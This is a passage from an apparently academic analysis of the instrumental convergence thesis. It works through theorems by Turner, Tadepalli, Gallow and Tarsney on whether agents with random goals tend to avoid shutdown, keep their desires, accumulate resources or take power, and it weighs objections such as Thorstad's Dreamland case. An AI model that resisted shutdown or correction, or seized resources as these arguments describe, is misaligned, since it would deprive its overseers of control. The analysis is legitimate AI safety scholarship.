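If shutdown is one of three end states, three different rewards can be assigned to those states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. With $n$ end states and $n$ different rewards, there are $n!$ arrangements, and shutdown gets the highest reward in $(n-1)!$ of them, or 1 in $n$.

The set of all the reward functions that one can make by rearranging the values of a given reward function is its orbit. Turner and colleagues describe each possible future by the discounted number of visits it makes to every state. The futures open to the agent after action $a$ contain a copy of those open to it after action $b$ if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set of futures into part of the first. Staying on, for example, contains a copy of shutting down, because we can swap the shutdown state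 with the workshop. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ or $b$ only by choosing $a$ or $b$ now. Then for every reward function $R$ and every discount factor,

$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): a\text{ is optimal and }b\text{ is not}\}\;\geq\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): b\text{ is optimal and }a\text{ is not}\}$$

The proof matches each arrangement of rewards in which only $b$ is optimal with one that favours $a$. Swapping the rewards of the paired states makes the rewards that favoured $b$ available through $a$, so $a$ becomes better than $b$. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour $a$ as favour $b$.

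This count gives every arrangement in an orbit the same weight. Any measure over goals does the same if it has permutation symmetry, meaning that swapping the values of outcomes doesn't change a goal's probability. The volume measure has this symmetry, but a measure based on the goals engineers give their systems might not.

The requirement for a copy also covers when rewards arrive. Suppose the robot can shut down in one step but must spend an extra step in a corridor, which has no reward, before it reaches the workshop or the library. The reward at either place then arrives one step later and is multiplied by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the robot prefers shutdown at 2 to the workshop at 3, because $0.5\times3$ is 1.5. Shutdown is now best in four of the six arrangements of the three end rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the workshop's reward counts as 2.7, and shutdown is again best in only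 two.

Under heavy discounting, as with the paperclip agent's one-month horizon, a capability gain that makes more end states reachable may therefore still not be worth the delay.

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries this theorem needs are hard to satisfy. They get much more general results for an agent that cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so that delays don't matter. This agent cares only about where it ends up, which can be a single state or a cycle that it repeats forever. Suppose one group of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another group, and no remaining outcome that could be uniquely best shares a state with either. Then at least as many members of every orbit favour the larger group. Such an agent will usually avoid shutdown if there are at least two other states where it could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player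 dies on touching a ghost, most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

### From a majority towards almost all

A single copy guarantees only that shutdown does not win the count. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that further copies strengthen the result. If one set of outcomes contains $k$ copies of another, then in every orbit the share of arrangements that rate the larger set at least as highly is

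$$\text{share}\;\geq\;\frac{k}{k+1}$$

Two copies guarantee two-thirds of reward functions, as with the robot's workshop and library, nine guarantee 90 per cent, and 99 guarantee 99 per cent. In a small environment with three places to settle other than shutdown, the new theorem guarantees three-quarters, where the earlier one guaranteed half. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once. The share approaches 1 as the number of copies grows, but in a finite environment it can always fall short of 1, so the theorem never establishes "almost all" in the strict sense. If the phrase is used in its ordinary sense to mean nineteen in twenty, guaranteeing that share would take 19 copies.

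We can count capability gains in the same way. If an agent can already reach $m$ end states and a gain adds $k$ more with no downside, the gain helps the goals for which one of the new states is best. Under the volume measure, these make up a share $k/(m+k)$ of all goals. Going from three end states to five helped two goals in five. Going from three to 3,000 would help 99.9 per cent of goals, and going from 3,000 to 3,300 would help about 9 per cent.

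The theorem counts a tie as rating the larger set at least as highly. Suppose a goal is all-or-nothing, with a reward of 1 in every end state that satisfies it and 0 in the others. If 500 of 1,000 end states satisfy the goal, shutdown is among them in half of the arrangements, and in those the agent gains nothing by staying on. The same would be true with a million end states if half of them satisfied the goal. Such goals are negligible under the volume measure, but many ordinary goals are roughly all-or-nothing.

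The size of the majority also depends on which outcomes the reward functions can distinguish. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. If a reward function can assign any number to any final screen, leaving the first room is best for a huge majority, since there are vastly more screens outside it. They note that a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a person. They also consider reward functions that depend only on what the player is carrying at the end. The player can end up with a key by staying in the first room, or with a sword, a torch or an amulet by leaving. Leaving therefore offers three copies of the option available by staying, which guarantees only that leaving is best for at least three-quarters of these reward functions.

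### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the result does not require them to. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every goal that makes it favour the first set into a goal that makes it favour the second. If several rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same goal, the majority grows as it does with copies. The condition holds for agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, agents that take the best of a few random options, and even agents that minimise their utility. It fails for a procedure that does the same thing whatever its goal.

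A satisficer, which accepts any option above some threshold, is also retargetable. Suppose the robot's three end states have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and the threshold is 3. The robot picks at random between the states with utilities 10 and 5. In two of the six ways to assign the utilities, shutdown has utility 0 and the robot always stays on. In the other four, it shuts down half the time.

Averaged over the six arrangements, the satisficer shuts down one time in three, as do a maximiser, a robot that picks an end state at random and a robot that seeks out the worst one. Shutdown is one of three end states, so any procedure that treats them alike apart from their utilities will choose it a third of the time. This makes the theorem more robust as a prediction of behaviour, but less useful as evidence that staying on serves the agent's goal, since even a robot trying to do as badly as possible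 by its own utility function stays on two times in three.

The result also depends on whether we rearrange the values of outcomes or of immediate actions. In the opening scene of *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has five actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder were fatal. If the agent values the actions themselves, four-fifths of the arrangements lead it to choose a fatal one. If it values where it ends up much later, most arrangements lead it to climb down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli think an agent that values the actions themselves is less worrying, but also less useful.

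A training method needs some ability to be retargetable over distant outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it never found the first key, and rearranging the rewards for items would not have got it out of the first room. Go-Explore, a later system, explores well enough to reach much more of the game's temple. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods in general become more retargetable as they improve. If so, agents would show these tendencies more strongly as they became more capable, even if their goals stayed the same.

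### Shutdown and takeover

Thorstad objects that Turner's theorem concerns shutdown, whereas people who fear that AI will disempower humanity need to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to do so. Thorstad thinks an AI's resistance to shutdown helps explain why we might be unable to switch off a system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try. An agent could also seek power in Turner's sense without trying to disempower humanity, for example by wanting to be in the best possible position to save the whales.

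Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A defender could try to support this conjecture with the earlier model of regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent indifferent to people would trade with them only while trade yielded more than taking what they have. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The larger supply of energy in space would not by itself give the agent a reason to leave Earth's alone, because it could take both, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's.

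Useful resources could lead to takeover in this way, but only if the agent has little concern for people and can overpower them. Thorstad is right that counting reward functions doesn't establish either condition. This objection matters less to the claim that capability gains serve most goals, because that claim isn't about takeover. The counting argument applies to an upgrade that makes more end states reachable, whether or not the upgrade harms anyone.

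### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection does affect that claim. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. These states might be harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Suppose we replace the robot's shutdown state with eight dream states, in any of which it can settle. There are now ten end states, and the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in eight arrangements out of ten.

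Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender with a dilemma. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, yet the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

Even if agents would enter Dreamland, they might not be harmless. In the model, nothing can disturb Dreamland, but a real one would run on computers that need electricity and that people could switch off. An agent that wanted to stay in its favourite dream might therefore have reason to secure a power supply before entering.

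The more promising reply is to count states as one outcome when they differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. The version of *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards for items already does this, because different screens count as one outcome if the player is carrying the same things. If a robot cares only about what it builds, states that differ only in the number of sheep are one outcome, and Dreamland contains no more outcomes than shutdown. Staying on then wins the count again, provided that the workshop and the library lead to buildings that differ in ways the robot cares about. But we now need to know something about what agents value before we can count. A robot that cares about sheep would divide the same environment into different outcomes, and it might well prefer Dreamland.

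### Values the agent does not have

Thorstad also argues that we can learn very little about any actual agent by rearranging its rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The count matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad compares this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he denies that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping is the best choice in only a quarter of the arrangements, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

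Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that the count weights every arrangement in an orbit equally, although some may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They offer the count as a guide for people who know nothing else about the goal, and add that even people who know more may find it difficult to avoid the dangerous arrangements.

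A defender can also argue that the count shows how precise designers need to be. If only one arrangement in a million is safe, a designer who picks blindly will almost certainly fail. This is a fair point, but rarity alone does not make a safe arrangement hard to find. There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, and people routinely dial the right one because they know it. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to avoid the worst goals.

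The goal an agent ends up with can also differ from the reward function used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a system during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward afterwards. They speculate that different reward functions would still produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, trained agents may be retargetable in the sense their theorem requires, though not necessarily with every arrangement equally likely. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to narrow the count to goals compatible with an agent's training.

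## Random desires over complete worlds

Gallow includes the goals about whole histories that Turner and colleagues leave out, such as building a factory without harming anyone in the process. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws its final goals (which he calls "desires") at random, and works out which acts those goals would make rational in a given decision.

Gallow asks whether Sia would pursue power, technology and so on, not just whether they would be valuable, because he thinks their value is too easy to show. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any drawbacks, then more of it always helps, but only in the sense that free birthday candles would never hurt, which is no reason to expect intelligent machines to seek them. If power instead means having more options, he doubts that it always helps, since more options take more thought and may make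 others resentful. Tarsney, who partly defends convergence, replies that even an elementary result can help us predict when an agent would take a risk to gain power.

### Drawing desires at random

Suppose that, for all Sia knows, the actual world is any one of $W_1$ to $W_N$. A world here is the whole of history, everywhere, including the times and places in which Sia doesn't exist. Sia's desires give each world a number $D(W_i)$, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. We don't know these numbers, so we treat each one as random, with a probability density $q_i$. For Gallow, Sia's desires are randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

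$$\mathbb{E}[D(W_i)]=\mu\quad\text{for every world }W_i$$

$$q_i(\mu+x)=q_i(\mu-x)\quad\text{for every world }W_i\text{ and every }x$$

$$D(W_1),\,D(W_2),\,\dots,\,D(W_N)\ \text{are mutually independent}$$

We expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, $\mu$. A world is as likely to exceed $\mu$ by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. If we learn that Sia loves one world, we learn nothing about how it rates any other, even one that differs only in the position of a single paperclip. Critics dispute this last assumption.

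The volume measure meets all three conditions. So do some measures without permutation symmetry, because Gallow lets the possible values of some worlds spread more widely than those of others. He takes the conditions to follow from the orthogonality thesis, under which knowing only that an agent is intelligent gives us no grounds to favour some desires over others. But he knows of no natural way to choose decisions at random, so he doesn't try to calculate how often a random agent in a random situation would seek technology. Some of his results hold in every decision, and the rest depend on which decision Sia faces.

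### Small worlds and grand worlds

Whether Sia can care about its own acts depends on how much detail a world includes. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, at least one world could result from more than one available act. In a grand-world decision, each world includes what Sia chose, so no world could result from more than one act.

Suppose three levers each deliver a known prize, and a fourth delivers one of the same three prizes at random. If the worlds include only the prize, no desires could make the fourth lever better than all the others, because one of the others always delivers a favourite prize. If the worlds also include the lever, Sia might prefer the fourth because she enjoys surprises. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many desires, but the proof doesn't establish what proportion of all desires these are.

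Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that most wants to calculate pi might have the chance to turn humanity's atoms to some other use, but it might not want to interrupt its calculation to do so. If a model's worlds leave out the agent's choice, the model excludes this possibility from the start. He points out that Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, work with small worlds.

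This is a good reason, but it affects the results. In a grand-world model, random desires attach a value to the act of upgrading itself, apart from anything the upgrade leads to. That value is as likely to be low as high, and any instrumental reason to upgrade must be weighed against it.

### A single decision

Some desires, like those of the one-month paperclip agent, count against pursuing a capability gain. Gallow compares acts two at a time to find out how common such desires are. He proves that for any two acts $a$ and $b$, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one if its desires are randomly sampled.

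We can see why by pairing each set of desires with its mirror image, $D^*(W)=2\mu-D(W)$. A world that was 5 above the average is 5 below it in the mirror image. The expected utility of every act flips in the same way:

$$EU_{D^*}(a)=2\mu-EU_D(a)$$

Each set of desires that favours $a$ over $b$ is therefore matched by an equally likely set that favours $b$ over $a$. The argument works for small worlds too.

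In a grand-world decision, no act can be best for more than half of randomly sampled desires, because the best act must beat every alternative and an act beats any given alternative only half the time. An act with fixed consequences therefore cannot serve "almost any" goal under Gallow's measure.

When there are at least three acts, some can still be likelier choices than others. Gallow now adds the assumption that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected utility of an act then follows a bell curve as well, centred on $\mu$, with standard deviation

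$$\sigma\,\lVert P_a\rVert,\qquad\text{where}\qquad\lVert P_a\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i}P_a(W_i)^2}$$

Here $P_a(W_i)$ is the probability of world $W_i$ if Sia performs act $a$. If the act is certain to lead to one world, $\lVert P_a\rVert$ is 1. If it could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, $\lVert P_a\rVert$ is 0.5, and with a hundred it is 0.1. When an act leaves a lot to chance, the good and bad worlds it could lead to tend to cancel out, so its expected utility is usually close to $\mu$. An act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best one available (and more likely to be the worst). In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probability that Sia chooses the act that leaves least to chance is about 38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the next and 29 per cent for the one that leaves most.

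These figures are each close to a third. Gallow warns that an option can be likelier than the alternatives without being likely. For example, someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

Even a very unpredictable act has some chance of being best. In a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, Gallow proves that Sia chooses each one with a probability of at least

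$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act's probability of being best comes close to the minimum when its expected utility is almost exactly $\mu$ and the expected utilities of the alternatives vary much more. The act is then best only if all $n-1$ alternatives fall below $\mu$, and each does so half the time.

### Does an upgrade leave more to chance?

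Gallow concludes from the bias towards predictable acts that random desires may weigh slightly against the things Bostrom expects almost any agent to want. Sia can't foresee which choices it will make once its mind has improved, so enhancement seems, "if anything", to leave more to chance. The results of new technology are also hard to predict. Even survival may leave more to chance than death if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent.

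But an agent can be unsure what it will do after an upgrade and still be confident that it will like the result. Suppose one of two doors hides prize $a$ and the other hides prize $b$. Sia can open a door at random, or it can first upgrade its reasoning and work out which prize is where. An onlooker who knows nothing about Sia's desires can't predict which prize it will get in either case, but Sia can predict that it will get the one it prefers if it upgrades.

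In a grand-world version of this choice, there are two worlds in which Sia upgrades and two in which it guesses. If it upgrades, it gets the better of its two worlds. If it guesses, it has an even chance of each of the other two, so the expected utility of guessing is the average of their utilities. With normally distributed desires, upgrading is the better choice about 70 per cent of the time. This agrees with Gallow's theorems, because guessing leaves more to chance here than upgrading does.

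His conclusion fits a different kind of enhancement, whose side effects Sia can neither foresee nor control. If an upgrade could lead to any of a hundred worlds, regardless of what Sia wanted, the values Sia assigns to those worlds would mostly cancel out, and Sia would seldom prefer the upgrade if it had several more predictable alternatives. Considering random desires can't tell us which kind of enhancement is more common in practice.

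### Keeping one's desires

An agent that makes a series of choices has to decide how far to rely on its later self. On the orthodox theory, a rational agent is a sophisticated chooser, which predicts what it will do at each later step and takes that into account now. On a rival theory, a rational agent is a resolute chooser, which picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility.

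Gallow illustrates the difference with a case in which Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has analysed Sia's program. If it foresaw that Sia would later hand over one paperclip, it has already given Sia 100; otherwise it has given nothing. Before that later choice, Sia can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow assumes that Sia chooses whichever act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If Sia doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. Once Sia knows the prediction, handing one over is just a loss. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, pays the 90 to stay ignorant and finishes with 9. A resolute Sia doesn't pay, hands over one paperclip as planned and finishes with 99.

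The sophisticated chooser would accept a loss to avoid information, even when the information is free. The usual theorem about the value of information doesn't cover this case, because the predictor can read Sia's mind.

Gallow finds that, in many simpler cases, random desires favour keeping those desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, but can first give itself new desires that would lead it to choose $a$. If it changes its desires, it ends up in the world where it has changed and has $a$. If it doesn't, it can choose the better of two other worlds, one with $a$ and one with $b$. Changing is best only if Sia values the first world more than both of the others, which happens at most half the time. If all three values have the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires in two cases out of three. The calculation assumes that Sia judges every world by its initial desires, which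 is the assumption at issue in the dispute over *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.

The bias doesn't hold in every decision. Suppose Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it gives Sia the goal of pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing that one restores the original goal. Sia does best to press the left button and let its goal change, since it could keep the goal only by never acting on it. But Gallow expects the bias to appear in a great many decisions. The bias would count against any upgrade that might change what the agent wants.

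### Keeping one's options

With random desires, Sia is also more likely to make choices that leave it more choices for later. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia can take the day's prize or wait for the next one, and the game ends when it takes a prize. Suppose there are five prizes, $a$ to $e$, and Sia has to take $e$ if it is still waiting on the fifth day. Four of the five possible plans then begin with waiting. Each plan is certain to lead to a particular world, so if desires are normally distributed, all five are equally likely to be best. A resolute Sia therefore waits on the first day 80 per cent of the time.

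A sophisticated Sia reaches the same figure in another way. It compares $a$ with the best of the four prizes it could take later, and $a$ is its favourite of the five only one time in five. With a hundred prizes, it would wait 99 per cent of the time. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the chance of taking $a$ at once can be anywhere between 1/16 and 1/2 under Gallow's three basic conditions, so waiting is still at least as likely as not.

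Waiting can be the right first move for nearly all random desires, because so many plans begin with it. This is true even though either of two prizes is equally likely to be preferred, and no complete plan is best for more than half of the desires.

An option that leaves more choices open does not always make survival more likely. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, so Gallow concludes that a resolute Sia would be much more likely to play. He gives no figure, but if the game allows at most two rounds and desires are normally distributed, Sia plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time.

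The example relies on two unusual features. Under randomly sampled desires, Sia's death is no worse, on average, than any other outcome. The safe option also ends the game, so Sia gains no further choices by taking it. Outside such games, an agent usually keeps its later choices if it survives and loses them if it dies. Gallow accepts that a bias towards more choices can overlap with a bias towards survival or resources in particular decisions, and denies only that they are the same.

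He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", because for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. This is a demanding test, since Bostrom claimed only that the means would help in a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions would not refute that.

### Single plans and groups of plans

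Gallow presented an early version of these results in *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2023. Jeremy Gillen objected in a comment that none of the models contains an act like acquiring resources, technology or intelligence, which an agent performs to be in a better position later. Gillen suggested a model with such an act, in which a thousand numbers describe the state of the world and an agent makes small edits to them over a million steps. The agent can also spend some steps gaining more control over later edits. Gillen expected the vast majority of random goals to favour doing this early.

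Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every decision, not about one model. He was confident that, of any two complete plans, each is as likely to be preferred as the other, but he was not sure what would happen in Gillen's model. An early act that opens up more choices has the advantage of beginning more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

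Gillen answered that comparing two complete plans is the wrong test. One plan might consist of a million small edits, and another of a single improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger edits. A random goal is equally likely to favour either plan, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement. Gillen therefore proposed applying Gallow's $1/n$ test to first acts instead of complete plans. In Gillen's model, the improvement makes each later edit ten times larger. To remove both of Gallow's effects, Gillen took chance out of the model and kept the number of available acts the same after the improvement.

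Gillen is right about the comparison, as Take or Wait illustrates. But the revised model doesn't show that most goals favour the improvement. In a much smaller version, an agent starts at 0 on a line and has ten moves. On each move it can step one unit left or right, or stay where it is. On the first move only, it can upgrade instead, after which each step covers ten units.

Suppose the agent gives every complete history its own independent value, drawn from the same distribution. There are four possible first moves, each followed by the same number of possible histories, so upgrading is best for exactly a quarter, or $1/n$, of random desires, and has no advantage. Now suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. Without the upgrade, it can move at most 10 units from its starting point. Upgrading is better for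 every target more than 15 units from that point, which is 85 per cent of the possible targets.

The environment is the same in both cases, so the difference in the advantage of larger edits comes entirely from the measure over goals. Gillen acknowledged only that this advantage depends "a little" on the choice of measure.

Another commenter doubted that Gallow's models correspond to reality at all. Gallow replied that his account of rationality was standard expected utility theory and that any objection should be to his distribution over desires. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, partly out of charity to the thesis, and he asked critics which distribution they would use instead. The question is fair, because nobody can say what most goals favour without choosing a distribution, but Gallow's own choice needs defending too. On the line, his distribution removes the advantage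 of the upgrade by making each step matter to the agent as much as where the steps lead, and a defender of convergence can reasonably doubt that many agents would have such goals.

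## Random goals when one choice leaves more options than another

Tarsney also gives agents random goals, but these goals concern only the final outcome, which different routes can reach. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree in which every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent picks the branch at some forks, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Any complete plan for the tree therefore gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery and compares situations by the lotteries available to the agent. If two lotteries are available, so is any mixture of them, because the agent can choose randomly between the plans that produce them.

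With these goals, an agent can rank the final outcomes in any way. The ranking doesn't have to come from adding up rewards that the agent collects step by step, as it does with the reward functions that Turner and colleagues counted.

### What counts as a random goal

Tarsney calls a utility function random if it is drawn from any distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must have permutation symmetry, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite. It must give nonzero probability to every set of goals that has nonzero volume, so that it rules out no region of goals. And it must give zero probability to complete indifference, because a system that rates all outcomes the same has no goal and hardly counts as an agent.

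The volume measure meets these conditions, but so do very different distributions. For example, a distribution can make it 99 per cent likely that an agent loves one outcome and cares very little for the rest, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the one it loves. Unlike Gallow's, these conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

Tarsney adds a weak grade of convergence to his strict and absolute grades. It requires only that a random agent be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the other. Each grade must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. An agent that is indifferent between the two situations tosses a coin, and the resulting choices count towards weak and strict convergence. Only absolute convergence guarantees that the higher-ranked situation is better for almost all goals.

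### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney takes an agent to have more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Relation | What the more powerful situation offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the old lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | All the old lotteries, with room around them in every direction | Absolute |
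| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the old lotteries and at least one more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the old lotteries, with room around it in every direction | Strict |

Suppose the outcomes are A, B and C, and each has a probability of one third whatever the agent does. A new ability adds the option of getting A for certain. This is a case of inclusion, and the ability helps an agent only if it prefers A to the average of B and C. Half of all goals meet that condition under the volume measure. The other agents have no use for the ability and toss a coin to decide whether to take it, so three-quarters of all agents take it.

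Now suppose that the new ability instead lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. It might make A slightly more likely and C slightly less. The old lottery now has room on every side, so this is a case of interiority. The agent's expected utility rises by

$$0.01\times(u_{\text{best}}-u_{\text{worst}})$$

This is above zero for every goal except complete indifference, which has probability zero. The general proof works the same way. It starts with the best lottery the agent could have had before and moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. The agent now has room to shift probability in every direction, so the improved lottery is available too.

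This result covers "almost all" goals in the strict sense, which Turner and Tadepalli's theorem never does in a finite environment. The proof also doesn't use permutation symmetry, so it would work equally well for a lopsided distribution, such as one based on the goals engineers actually give their systems, as long as complete indifference still had probability zero.

But interiority is hard to satisfy. If the agent could already guarantee A, no new ability would help the agents whose favourite is A, who by symmetry make up a third of the total. Tarsney accepts that real options are rarely, if ever, related by inclusion or interiority, because most choices rule out something that another would have allowed. He thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to meeting these conditions when they help an agent do whatever it wants, though he admits that this involves considerable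 idealisation. He makes a similar case for survival. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing, assuming nobody reacts to it merely because it is still there.

The two permuted relations allow for an agent that gains control over different outcomes from those it controlled before. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries:

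| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B in the top row gives the middle row, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus an extra option. Yet agents are equally likely to go either way, because those that prefer A to B go up and those that prefer B to A go down. The extra option helps only agents that would go down even without it.

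When the agent can shift probability in every direction, the larger set does have an advantage, though it can be small. Suppose going up gives an 80 per cent chance of A and 10 per cent each of B and C. Going down gives an 80 per cent chance of B and 10 per cent each of A and C, but the agent can then move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Some agents that slightly prefer A to B go down to gain this control, but agents that strongly prefer A still go up. Under the volume measure, only about 55 per cent of agents go down.

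### Free information

Free information is the best-known gain that can't make an agent worse off. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard theorem in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

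Suppose an agent can run a free test with possible results $e_1, e_2$ and so on before it chooses an act $a$. The theorem is that

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;\geq\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)$$

On the left, the agent sees the result and then picks the best act for it, while on the right it picks one act to cover every result. Choosing separately for each result can't do worse, because the agent could always choose the same act each time. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms adds that the gain is strictly positive if there is any chance the result will change the decision.

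For example, a paperclip maker has a batch of steel that is equally likely to be soft or hard. Its machine's fast setting makes 100 clips from soft steel but only 20 from hard, and the slow setting makes 70 from either. Without a test, the fast setting averages 60 clips, so the paperclip maker chooses the slow one and gets 70. With a free test, it uses the fast setting for soft steel and the slow one for hard, and averages 85. If the slow setting made 110 clips from either kind, the test wouldn't increase its output.

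In Tarsney's terms, free information never takes a lottery away, but this doesn't tell us how many goals it actually helps. Suppose an agent has $n$ acts, the world may be in any of $m$ states, and each combination of act and state leads to its own outcome. Under the volume measure, learning the state helps unless the same act is best in every state, so the share of goals it helps is

$$1-\frac{1}{n^{\,m-1}}$$

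Free information can help half of all goals when there are two acts and two states, and 99 per cent when there are ten acts and three states. In a complicated situation it can therefore help very nearly all goals, but the exceptions never shrink to a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes that the test leaves everything else as it was. Skyrms recalls a counterexample from a film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn properly from the result. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has good reason to refuse the test. Finally, the theorem fails for agents that treat their own acts as evidence about what has already happened, as Sia did when it gave up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction.

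Skyrms extends the theorem to an agent that gets no new evidence and only thinks. The agent just has to trust its thinking, meaning that its current probabilities match the average of those it expects to end up with. This makes the theorem relevant to intelligence as well as observation, since some cognitive enhancements help an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. But an agent that suspects an upgrade will distort its beliefs is in much the same position as the prisoner.

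### Two kinds of control that we cannot rank

If we could give every situation a single score for power, we could predict that agents with random goals would tend to choose the situation with the higher score. Tarsney considers a natural candidate, which is the highest probability the agent can give to getting an outcome in a given set, averaged over every possible set of outcomes. He proves that no score, including this one, can rank every pair of situations and still predict choice under all the distributions he allows.

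His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the first power lets an agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets an agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The candidate score is about 0.65 for both powers.

Consider two kinds of agent. One is easy to please and gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. The other is hard to please and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Their expected utilities are:

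| | With removal | With promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent removes the one outcome it dislikes, and the other agent promotes the one outcome it wants. A distribution containing only one of these kinds of agent would break Tarsney's second condition, because it would rule out most goals. Spreading a tiny probability over all the other goals fixes this and barely changes the prediction. So nearly every agent chooses removal under one permissible distribution and promotion under another. Any complete ranking must put one power above the other or treat them as equal, and in every case it makes a false prediction for at least one of these distributions.

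Under the volume measure, an agent is equally likely to prefer either power. It prefers removal if its two middle outcomes have a higher total utility than its best and worst outcomes, which happens half the time.

### When the gain has a price

As Tarsney points out, interiority also lets us predict that agents will accept some risk to gain capability. For example, the ability to move one percentage point of probability is worth 0.01 times the gap between an agent's best and worst outcomes, and the most the agent can lose in a failed attempt is that entire gap. Every agent with any preferences about the outcomes would therefore accept a risk of failure below 1 per cent to get it.

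For larger costs, the answer depends much more on the distribution of goals. As an illustration, suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent can take a known prize, or it can give up that prize and seek a capability. With probability $p$ it succeeds and picks the best of $k$ other prizes; otherwise it gets 0. Let $u_0$ be the utility of the known prize and $M$ the highest utility among the others. The average value of $M$ is $k/(k+1)$, so

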